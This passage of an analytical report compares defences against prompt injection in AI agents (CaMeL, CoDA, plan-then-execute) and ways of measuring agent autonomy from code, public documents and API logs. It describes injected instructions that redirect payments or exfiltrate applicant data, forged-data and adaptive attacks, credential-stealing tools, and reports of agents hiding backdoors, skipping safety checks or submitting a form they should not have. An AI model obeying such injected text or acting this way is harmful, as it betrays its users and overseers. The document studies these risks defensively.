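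A plan-then-execute system writes a list of tool calls and leaves blanks for values it doesn't know yet. An attacker's text can't add a call, but it can affect what the model writes in the blanks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The boss's address is already in the plan, so text planted in the calendar can change what the email says but not who receives it. In the example of Bob's notes, the recipient is left blank, so an attacker's text could change it.

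In the dual-LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead. The quarantined model finds the address, and the program stores it under a name such as `$VAR`, which the privileged model can use without seeing the address itself. The attacker can still corrupt the address, but not the choice of attachment, because that came from the user's request.

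In the code-then-execute design, the privileged model writes a complete program. The best-known example is CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. For this request, the program might be:

```
notes = read_notes("Bob")
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment="report.pdf")
```

CaMeL also checks the data flow. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against policies a developer has written. A policy for `send_email` might require that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment. If the attacker's address isn't among the report's permitted readers, the interpreter blocks the email.

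The labels can't show whether the address is really Bob's. If Bob has moved to another company and his notes give his new address, the same policy blocks the email the user wanted. If the attacker is a colleague who is allowed to read the report, the policy allows the email to the forged address.

### What AgentDojo tests

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software, banking, Slack messaging and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attack goals. Pairing each task with the attack goals for the same setting gives 949 combinations. Researchers measure the share of tasks an agent completes and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, called the attack success rate.

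In one banking task, the user asks the agent to update their address from a file. The file holds a landlord's letter with the new address, and an attacker has inserted an instruction in it to redirect a recurring payment. In one experiment, an unprotected agent changed the address and redirected the payment. Because it had completed the user's task, the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

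### What a fixed plan stops

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts the 144 combinations in the banking tasks by what the attacker would need. In 97 of them, about two-thirds, the attack requires tool calls or file reads that would not appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, summarizing recent transactions requires no payment tool, so a fixed plan should block any attempt to steal money.

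In the other 47, the plan could be enough to carry out the attack. *IPIGuard* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay for an order, while the agent also reads an injected instruction to transfer money to another account. Both tasks need the payment tool, so the attacker only has to change the details of a payment already in the plan.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched off, leaving only the fixed plan and the separation of the two models. One attack succeeded in 240 completed runs with GPT-5.2, and four in 382 with MiMo-v2.5. Two of the five successful attacks came in a task where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, so the attacker could choose the steps.

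Those attacks mostly try to give the model new instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added 108 attacks that instead forge information the agent relies on, such as who sent a message. It tested several defences on 96 AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-5.2 throughout.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
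| Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with its normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

With no added defence, 0.2% of AgentDojo's standard instruction attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2, compared with almost half of the forged-data attacks. The plan-then-execute system helped only a little against the forged data, because a false sender or account number fits into a correct plan.

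Even CaMeL's normal policies hardly improved on having none. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that removed the label from any value the quarantined model extracted from a tool's output, so the policies treated the value as trusted. The address from Bob's notes would be one such value. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but CaMeL then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Choi and colleagues had also extended the policies to cover the agent's final answers, which may have lowered CaMeL's completion rate further.

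Garby and colleagues found a similar drop in the number of tasks solved. CaMeL solved 67% to 71% of the banking tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times. But in both studies, checking the data flow reduced the number of tasks solved by much more than CaMeL's near-perfect security record would suggest.

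One response is to allow exceptions in the plan. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose planning model can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. Both successful attacks were on a task in which the user asks the agent to pay whatever a file specifies, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

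No check on where data comes from can tell the real bill from the forged one in that task, because both arrive in the same file. The invoice pipeline has the same problem with every email, so an approved list of supplier accounts would protect it better than labels would.

### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wording, so a developer can tune a defence until those particular attacks fail. A real attacker can see how an attack turns out and try again. An adaptive test imitates this by searching for wording that defeats the defence.

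Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, show how much more often attacks can succeed when the attacker revises the wording after each failure. Their attacker could make up to 100 attempts at each combination of task and attack goal, and a language model explained why each failed attempt had fallen short. Against an unprotected agent running on the model DiffusionGemma, the attack success rate rose from 5% with fixed wording to 95% on the Slack tasks, and from zero to 74% on the travel tasks.

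The 0.2% that Choi and colleagues measured for instruction attacks on GPT-5.2 shows that the model resists a set of attacks its developers could have known about, not that it is immune.

Cardei and colleagues' own defence, CoDA (Policy-Constrained Diffusion Agents), fixes a policy in advance and lets the agent choose its own steps within it. Before the agent reads any outside text, a person or a model uses the user's request to decide which tools the agent may use. The policy can also restrict sensitive details, such as who may receive a message.

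CoDA enforces the policy while a diffusion language model is writing. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a diffusion model starts with noise or blanks and repeatedly revises the whole passage. At each revision, CoDA finds the tool names and restricted details in the draft and rules out forbidden values. If the policy permits only Alice as a recipient, the attacker can't get Eve's name into the recipient field, however persuasive the injected text is.

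The results with DiffusionGemma under adaptive attack were:

| Tasks | Attack success, no policy | Attack success, ideal policy | Attack success, model-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Office software | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Banking | 78% | 0% | 9% to 12.5% |

People created the ideal policies by revising a model's draft over several rounds and checking the result. Cardei and colleagues also refined some of these policies using test results, and treat the ideal policies as an upper limit on what a policy could achieve. For the last column, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a policy for every task in a single attempt, without seeing any attack. On the banking tasks, attackers succeeded in about one case in ten.

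The design of the banking policies may explain some of those failures. CoDA can restrict a payment's recipient only if the user's request includes information to base the restriction on, such as an account number. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, the policy can only allow or forbid the payment tool as a whole. The ideal policies prevented every attack, but agents using them completed only 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 51% to 55% under the model-written policies. Some of the extra security may therefore have come from forbidding actions that users wanted.

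The policy seems to matter more for security than the diffusion model does. When Cardei and colleagues applied the ideal policies only once, at the end of the writing process, attacks succeeded in at most 1.6% of cases in any of the four settings. But the agents completed fewer tasks, and none in banking. Enforcing the policy throughout the process mostly helps the model finish its work within the policy's limits.

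### When the plan is written, and who can influence it

These results partly support the ladders. Writing the steps before reading untrusted text works like a set of permissions for a single request. In the expected-harm formula, it removes the attack risk from every action that isn't in the plan. Unlike an ordinary agent with the same tools, a workflow gets this protection automatically, because its developer wrote the steps before the untrusted text arrived.

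But a system's rung doesn't record when it settles its steps or what it has read by then.

| System | Likely rung in Hugging Face's ladder | When it settles its steps | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice pipeline | Simple processor, no stars | Before anyone uses it | The payee and the amount |
| Ordinary agent | Multi-step agent, two stars | During the run | The steps and their details |
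| CoDA with an ideal policy | Multi-step agent, two stars | During the run, within limits set beforehand | Whatever the policy leaves open |
| CaMeL without policies | Code agent, three stars | After the request, before reading outside text | Details taken from outside text |

CaMeL's model writes a new program for each request, which puts it near the free-agent end of the scale. Yet outsiders have less influence over its steps than over those of an ordinary agent, which is closer to the fixed-workflow end. CoDA's agent and the ordinary agent are at the same point on the scale, but adaptive attacks that usually succeed against one fail against the other.

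The protection also disappears if untrusted text reaches a model before it has planned its steps. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without data-flow policies. A user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and an attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent and the database agent followed the same plans as they would have without the attack. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

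Across five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successes came from text passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues eliminated these by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels, so that each agent planned without seeing the data. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

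A planned program can also change after a failure. If a CaMeL program stops with an error, the model writes another one using the error message, which may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues point out that this comes with no formal guarantee. Randori avoids the problem by testing and rewriting its program in an artificial environment, and running it on real data only when it works. Its plan is therefore complete before the attacker's text can affect it, unlike the plans of agents that improvise when a safety check fails.

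### Tasks that can't be planned beforehand

Planning first means agents complete fewer tasks, even without data-flow policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL, without policies, lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points, so it may shrink as models improve.

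Part of the difficulty is that CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can search a database and then find a date in the result. CaMeL's planner needs the format in advance, so the researchers added descriptions of every tool's output before testing the system.

In other tasks, the right next step depends on earlier results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that answers questions from company databases. If it has to plan every step first, it can still run a query and chart the results, but it can't notice that they don't answer the question and try a different table. An assistant that tidies files has a similar problem when the right command depends on what an earlier one found. Broad commands such as "find" and "move" make a plan more flexible, but they are also more useful to an attacker, who could use them to put private files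 on a public drive.

Many jobs lose much less when their steps are fixed in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant should rarely need to choose its actions based on what strangers write, so a sufficiently flexible plan would cover most requests. Putting the structure into code can even improve performance. Qi and colleagues report that their system, in which code controls the steps and Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes the judgements, completed 86.8% of tasks on a test of computer use in at most 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. Because the model can still choose which branch the program takes, this result supports structured programs, but not plans that stay the same whatever the system finds. Qi and colleagues also accept that an agent may be better suited to open-ended research.

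The invented coding agent can't plan its work beforehand either. It has to read the bug report and the code before it can tell which files need changing, and an outsider may have written both. Its operator could set a policy in advance, as CoDA does, but any useful policy would have to let the agent edit files and run programs. The operator would still need the container to limit what an attacker could do with those permissions.

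## Can autonomy be measured from code and documentation?

Operators write their policies, plans and container settings before an agent reads anything from outside, so someone else could read these and judge how much freedom the system has without running it. Cihon and colleagues tried this on ten applications. Their published scores also allow a small test of the autonomy scales, because they show whether the applications with the freest control flow could also do the most.

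### Scoring an agent without running it

The usual way to measure an agent's autonomy is to give it tasks and watch what it does. This requires a test environment for every agent and every new version, and a dangerous agent may do damage during the test. Reading the code takes fewer resources and is safer, and a developer can do it early, while the design is still easy to change. Cihon and colleagues hoped eventually to apply this method to every open-source application built with AutoGen, the agent framework they studied.

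The researchers defined five attributes with three levels each. Two concern a system's impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the developer orchestrated the agents' interactions, whether the agents consult a person, and whether anyone can observe what they do. For each attribute, the researchers listed settings in AutoGen code that suggest which level applies.

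| Attribute | What to look for | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Code execution off | Code execution off, but the agent may call prepared functions | Code execution not switched off |
| Environment | `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Container, no browser set up | Container with a browser | No container |
| Orchestration | `max_rounds` or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | At most one round | A limit above one | No limit set |
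| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | `ALWAYS` | `TERMINATE`, or a mixture | `NEVER` |
| Observability | Code for displays and logs | A display for users | Logs or traces | Neither |

Orchestration is the closest of the five to control-flow autonomy, because its lowest level is a flow the developer fixed in advance. But the middle and higher levels differ in whether the interaction has to end, not in who chooses the next step. If the operator of the invented coding agent capped its runs at 100 rounds, its score would drop from higher to middle, even though the model would choose each step as freely as before.

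Some other settings are also rough guides. The lowest environment score is for systems with limited internet access, memory and computing power, but the settings show only that the system has a container and no browser. AutoGen's default container has internet access. With `ALWAYS`, an agent asks for human input after every step, but it may carry on after a delay if the developer has set an automatic reply. An agent that consults its user may also direct several sub-agents that never consult the user.

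The score for actions, like Hugging Face's stars, doesn't depend on what a function does. If a developer rebuilt the invoice pipeline in AutoGen, its `pay` function would get the same middle score as a weather lookup.

### How far did the raters agree?

Three researchers scored ten applications. Five were the most popular projects that depended on AutoGen, judged by their stars on GitHub, and the researchers picked five others as significant in some way. They measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

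κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree. Three raters form three pairs, so if two of them choose "middle" and the third chooses "higher", one pair in three agrees. P_e is the share that would be expected to agree if the raters assigned scores at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

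The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. Only two of the five attributes met that standard individually. The last column of the table below is an estimate of P, calculated from the published kappa and the raters' final agreed scores.

| Attribute | Kappa | Applications scored lower / middle / higher | Estimated share of rater pairs that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
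| Orchestration | 0.67 | 2 / 5 / 3 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | 2 / 1 / 7 | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 1 / 2 / 7 | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 5 / 5 / 0 | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 0 / 2 / 8 | 78% |

Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was lowest for actions, which matter most for harm. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can write their own tools or add a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't determine what a system can do. A rater who sees that code execution is off may miss a custom function in another file that deletes records.

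The figure for actions is low partly because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions, and when most scores are the same, raters often agree by chance. If the final scores are a fair guide to the individual ones, the raters agreed on actions almost as often as on orchestration. But a useful measure would reliably identify the few applications with narrower tools, and with a kappa of 0.30, this one probably doesn't.

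The overall kappa makes the method look more reliable than it is, for a similar reason. Pooling the five attributes spreads the scores more evenly across the levels, which reduces the agreement expected by chance and raises kappa. The kappas for the individual attributes average only about 0.54.

The raters found it hard to decide whether logs that help a developer also give users a meaningful view of what an agent does. The published results on observability are also inconsistent. According to the paper's text, no system received a "lower" score, but its table lists five applications at that level and none at "higher". The error is probably in the text, because the authors suggest that open-source developers tend to keep logs, which would explain why no application scored "higher".

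### Did the freest applications also have the most reach?

Cihon and colleagues didn't examine whether their attributes rise and fall together, but their scores make it possible to check.

| Application | Orchestration | Actions | Environment | Human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRag_Ollama | Lower | Middle | Lower | Lower |
| Composio | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| AutoTx | Middle | Middle | Middle | Higher |
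| Dream Team | Middle | Higher | Middle | Higher |
| h2oGPT | Middle | Higher | Higher | Middle |
| AutoGen Studio | Middle | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Sibyl System | Middle | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-Academic | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Langflow | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Letta | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Ten applications make 45 pairs, and in 31 of them the two orchestration scores differ. If the ladders are a good guide, the application with the higher orchestration score should usually score higher on the other attributes too. The counts below are a new calculation from the published scores, and the paper does not report them.

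| Attribute compared with orchestration | Pairs that agree in direction | Pairs that disagree | Pairs tied on this attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 14 | 2 | 15 |
| Actions | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Human in the loop | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| Observability | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The first two rows support the ladders. When two applications differed in both respects, the one with freer orchestration nearly always had the less restricted environment and the broader actions. Developers who gave their agents more freedom seem to have also given them more power. Orchestration did not reliably predict whether an application consulted its user, and freer applications tended to be easier to observe.

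All three exceptions in the first two rows involve Composio, a platform on which users build their own agents. Its developers consistently overrode AutoGen's default container, and it can run arbitrary code in an unconstrained environment without consulting anyone. GraphRag_Ollama, by contrast, uses prepared tools in a constrained environment and always consults its user. Both have the lowest orchestration score of the ten applications, so ranking by orchestration alone would not distinguish them.

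GPT-Academic departs from the pattern in the other direction. Its agents' interactions have no set end, and it can run any code outside a container, but it always consults its user. It accounts for six of the seven disagreements about human involvement.

Ten applications are too few to prove much, and the 45 pairs aren't 45 separate pieces of evidence because each application appears in nine of them. Eight of the 14 agreements on environment and seven of the ten on actions involve GraphRag_Ollama. Without it, there are six agreements and two disagreements on environment, and three agreements and one disagreement on actions. On human involvement, there are two agreements and seven disagreements, so freer orchestration would mostly go with more consultation.

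At least one pair of scores is also doubtful. According to the paper's text, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama each have one sub-agent that waits for a person and others that don't. Under the listed settings, both should get the middle score for human involvement, but the table gives Dream Team the highest and GraphRag_Ollama the lowest. If both had middle scores, the count would be nine against nine.

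The five attributes in the calculation also don't record whether outsiders can write what the model reads or whether anyone can undo what the system does, and both affect harm.

### Programs that read agent code

Cihon and colleagues proposed AI-assisted grading to cover more applications. Researchers have since built several programs that inspect agent code, but most look for security faults instead of scoring autonomy.

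*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest surveys, collected 5,399 Python projects built with five popular frameworks. Its program maps each project's agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules, and the routes by which control and data can pass between them. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand its work to an operations agent, which can send email once someone approves. The code defines this handover in a setting rather than an ordinary function call, so conventional analysis tools may miss it. The map includes the handover as part of a route from a web search to an outgoing email, with an approval step along the way.

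The program flags a project if text in a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the influenced text can end up in that tool's arguments. It flagged 238 projects, or 4.4%, with 4,357 such routes from prompt to tool in total. The most common consequence was sending something outside the system, followed by access to files. The code permits these routes but doesn't show whether a model will ever take one. For example, the research agent might never hand over its work.

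Other researchers have worked on the attribute that Cihon's raters found most difficult. In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) determine what each tool can do from its code rather than trusting its description. They give the example of a tool described as providing a weather forecast that also reads a file of credentials and sends the contents to an outsider. The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so it would call this one without any sign of a problem. Santra and colleagues cite earlier studies that found descriptions and code differ in 10% to 13% of cases.

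ACaM first uses fixed rules to trace how data moves through the code. It then asks a language model about points the rules can't settle, such as whether a condition is a permission check. The model can add to the rules' findings but can't override them. On 24 hand-labelled agents, ACaM scored 98.3% on a measure that counts both missed capabilities and false alarms. This task differs from giving an agent one of three scores, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a kappa of 0.30. The result does suggest that much of the difficulty with actions came from relying on a few settings.

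ACaM also covers what tools can do in combination. In another example, two tools each look harmless alone. One fetches news and leaves its access token in memory that all the tools share. The other uploads that memory, including the token, to a server that stores the user's preferences.

Across 43 agents, the program found 123 routes to running code or exposing credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each one exists in the code. They also built working attacks for ten of the more serious faults. Several of these attacks don't depend on any decision by the model, so a fixed pipeline containing the same code would be open to them too.

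*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a program that searches an agent's orchestration for loops in which the agent could repeat a costly or state-changing action without an effective limit. This check is more thorough than asking whether a developer has set a maximum number of rounds, because a limit on one loop may not cover another.

Counting dangerous operations reveals very little. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) reports 23,866 candidate security-sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories, and only two repositories had none. If nearly every agent contains such operations, it is more useful to know what information can reach them and what restrictions they run under, as the paper also argues.

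### How stable are automated ratings?

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing so far to AI-assisted grading, but its scheme rates how well a particular release of an agent protects against harm, not how autonomous the agent is. Language models rate 40 features, such as a limit on run length or an approval step before consequential actions, and fixed rules turn the ratings into one of eight levels.

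Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public repositories. When the judges saw the same evidence a second time, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the researchers changed which files the judges saw, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. In the main results, 12 of the 30 repositories got no definite level because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files. The choice of files mattered because each judge could read at most 90,000 characters per agent. Models that can read more at once may reduce this problem, but human raters also have to decide where to look.

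Code and documentation alone can't place a release above the scheme's third-lowest level. To place it higher, someone must run the agent and show that its safeguards work. The reason, according to Naik and colleagues, is that the code may contain an approval step that a setting switches off in production.

### What no reader of the code can see

The production setting is one of several facts that may be missing from a repository, however carefully someone reads it.

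The most important information missing from code is probably what its credentials allow. Programs normally load passwords and tokens when they start, so the code contains only a name such as `NEWS_API_TOKEN`. That name could refer to a token that can only fetch headlines or to one that controls a whole account. At PocketOS, the code for the agent's task would not have shown that the token the agent found could delete the live database. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a program that scans deployment files, credentials and privilege settings along with the code. That helps when developers keep those files in the repository, but the service that issued a token holds the full list of what it allows.

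Some tools run on another company's servers, where outsiders can't read their code and the company can change it at any time. ACaM also excludes programs that modify themselves after deployment and those built to defeat analysis. Its program marks anything it can't resolve as unknown rather than safe, so readers at least know where to ask questions.

The code may specify which model an agent uses, but it doesn't show how that model behaves. In Ma and colleagues' experiment on failing safety checks, one model kept every protection, while another with the same tools and freedom skipped most of them. Someone who read only the orchestration code would have rated the two agents the same.

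Code and documentation also don't show users' habits. Two companies may install the same agent with the same approval step, but a clerk at one may check every request while a clerk at the other accepts them all. Cihon and colleagues ask a related question, whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after each mouse click. The answer may depend on what each can do between requests. Usage records can provide some of this information, but they exist only once an agent is running.

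Reading a system's code helps identify the possible harmful actions in the expected-harm formula. It reveals much less about how often the system will run, how often it will err, or how many people will attack it. The invoice pipeline's code also doesn't show the most money the pipeline can lose in a day, because that depends on limits at the bank.

### Scoring agents from public documents

Outsiders can't read the code of most commercial agents, so researchers comparing them have to rely on what the developers publish, as the AI Agent Index does. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers described their agents' abilities in detail but gave limited information about safety. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents, 23 of them fully closed-source, as they stood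 on 31 December 2025.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from websites, documentation, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They ran no experiments, and even for the open-source agents they used the documentation instead of the code. They rated autonomy on the five levels that Feng and colleagues had proposed, which depend on the user's role:

- L1: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
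- L2: the user and the agent plan and work together.
- L3: the agent leads and consults the user.
- L4: the agent involves the user only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval.
- L5: the user can only watch.

Chat assistants were mostly rated L1 to L3 and browser agents L4 to L5. Business platforms had two ratings because people build an agent at L1 or L2, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5 when triggered by an event such as a new email. Many products don't have a single level. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, ranges from L1 to L4 depending on the mode its user selects.

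The invoice pipeline would be at L5, although it is at the bottom of Hugging Face's ladder. But the Index can't be used to compare such pipelines with agents, because it includes only products that can choose their own tools, change things on a computer and handle a range of tasks.

Two agents in the Index with similar autonomy levels can differ greatly in what they can affect. Breeze, HubSpot's business platform, reaches L5 when its agents start automatically. Staufer and colleagues note that these agents mainly work with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits their effect on the outside world. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, is at L4 to L5 and acts on the open web. Security researchers have shown that attackers can take control of it through hidden instructions on a web page, and Perplexity documents no sandbox for it. Breeze could still damage the records of the company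 using it, so its confinement protects outsiders more than that company.

Buyers would need to know about such limits, but developers seldom describe them.

| Information found in public documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Limits on tool permissions | 8 |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Safety evaluations of the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |

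For 23 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no information about safety testing by outsiders. Across all the agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields. A missing entry doesn't mean a safeguard is missing, since a developer may run every agent in a strong sandbox and never mention it. The Index uses "none found" where the researchers found no information and "none" where they confirmed something doesn't exist.

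The gaps are also uneven. Safety fields were empty for 66% of entries on business platforms and 60% on browser agents, but 44% on chat assistants, which usually have the lowest autonomy. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Anyone using these documents to relate autonomy to safeguards would therefore have the least information about the most autonomous agents.

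The reliability of the autonomy levels is hard to judge. A second researcher reviewed all 1,350 entries, and the team resolved discrepancies in only 37. But many of the entries are facts such as a price or a release date, and the team doesn't publish a separate agreement figure for the autonomy levels. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries on their products. About a quarter of the companies replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

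## Do autonomy and risk go together in agents now in use?

Public documents show what a developer chose to disclose about an agent, but not what customers do with it. A company that runs a model can see more because every request passes through its servers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026, and each has one score for autonomy and another for risk.

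### How Anthropic scored the calls

Anthropic had its model Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using context that included the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. A risk score of 1 means that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following a person's explicit instructions, and a high score means that it is operating independently. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement instead of writing criteria for each level, so it treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

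Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. It published ten examples, including these seven:

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding backdoors that steal access keys in ordinary-looking software features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who ask for them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
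| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Running automated checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

An agent that shows medical records does only what its user asks, but a mistake could expose private information. The health checks run with little human direction, and a faulty check usually matters less. The backdoor cluster is high in both autonomy and risk.

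About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible.

The sample still contains about 8,000 irreversible actions. If they were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in a few kinds of agent, but Anthropic can't check because it has no reliable way to group API calls into runs.

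### What the scores can't show

The ten published clusters can't show whether risk and autonomy go together, because Anthropic picked five for their high risk and five for their high autonomy. No cluster that was low on both could appear, and picking cases this way tends to produce a negative correlation even when two scores are unrelated. The correlation of about −0.5 between risk and autonomy in these clusters is therefore not evidence that freer agents do safer things.

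Anthropic also plotted all the clusters, and describes the high-risk, high-autonomy corner as "sparsely populated but not empty". That corner could be sparse even if risk and autonomy were unrelated, because most of the actions are low-risk. In that case, if 5% of clusters were high-risk and 30% were highly autonomous, only 1.5% would be both.

With scores for every cluster, we could calculate a proper correlation, but it still wouldn't show whether freedom makes a system more harmful. The risk score mainly reflects how bad the consequences could be if an action went wrong, which is the severity term in the expected-harm formula. Freedom to choose steps is supposed to raise the chance of an error or a successful attack. For example, a free agent and a fixed script that make the same payment could get the same risk score even if the agent pays the wrong person ten times as often.

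The autonomy score also doesn't measure control flow. The system-health checks ran at regular intervals, and some may have followed a fixed list of steps, but they could score high because nobody was giving instructions at the time. A coding agent carrying out a user's detailed request might choose hundreds of its own steps and still get low scores for many of them. The invented invoice pipeline wouldn't be in the sample, because the developer's code calls `pay` and Anthropic would see no tool call.

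Scoring calls one at a time misses harm that comes from combining them, such as reading a private file and then opening a web address. It also gives long jobs more weight. An agent that edits a file 200 times adds 200 calls to the total, while one that makes a single bank transfer adds one. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls.

Many of the riskiest calls may also have been tests. Anthropic can't tell whether a cryptocurrency trade really took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. The backdoor cluster, the clearest published case of high risk and high autonomy together, may therefore have had no victims. But calls made during tests aren't always harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it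 shouldn't have, although the company says the known cases had minimal impact.

### Less human involvement in harder tasks

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic suggests two reasons why people oversee agents less closely on complex tasks. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to monitor the agent instead of approving each step.

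This doesn't show that people supervise risky work less, because complexity is not the same as risk. Changing one line of a live payment system may be more dangerous than writing a whole compiler in a container.

The figures for human involvement are also upper limits. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Even when a person is involved, they may have little influence. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one of the reasonable options. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, though a log of their sessions would show an expert in charge of each decision.

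### How operators' choices can hide the effect

Operators may avoid using free agents for dangerous jobs. This could make autonomy look safe even if it makes every job riskier.

Suppose a company has 1,000 low-stakes jobs, in which an error costs £10, and 1,000 high-stakes jobs, in which an error costs £1,000. Free agents make errors in 4% of runs and workflows in 2%, on both kinds of job. The company gives agents most of the low-stakes jobs and few of the high-stakes ones.

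| | Low-stakes runs | High-stakes runs | Error rate | Average harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free agents | 900 | 100 | 4% | £4.36 |
| Workflows | 100 | 900 | 2% | £18.02 |

In these invented figures, agents look about four times safer on average, even though using an agent doubles the expected harm of any given job. If the company relied on those averages and moved all its high-stakes work to agents, the expected harm of each job moved would rise from £20 to £40.

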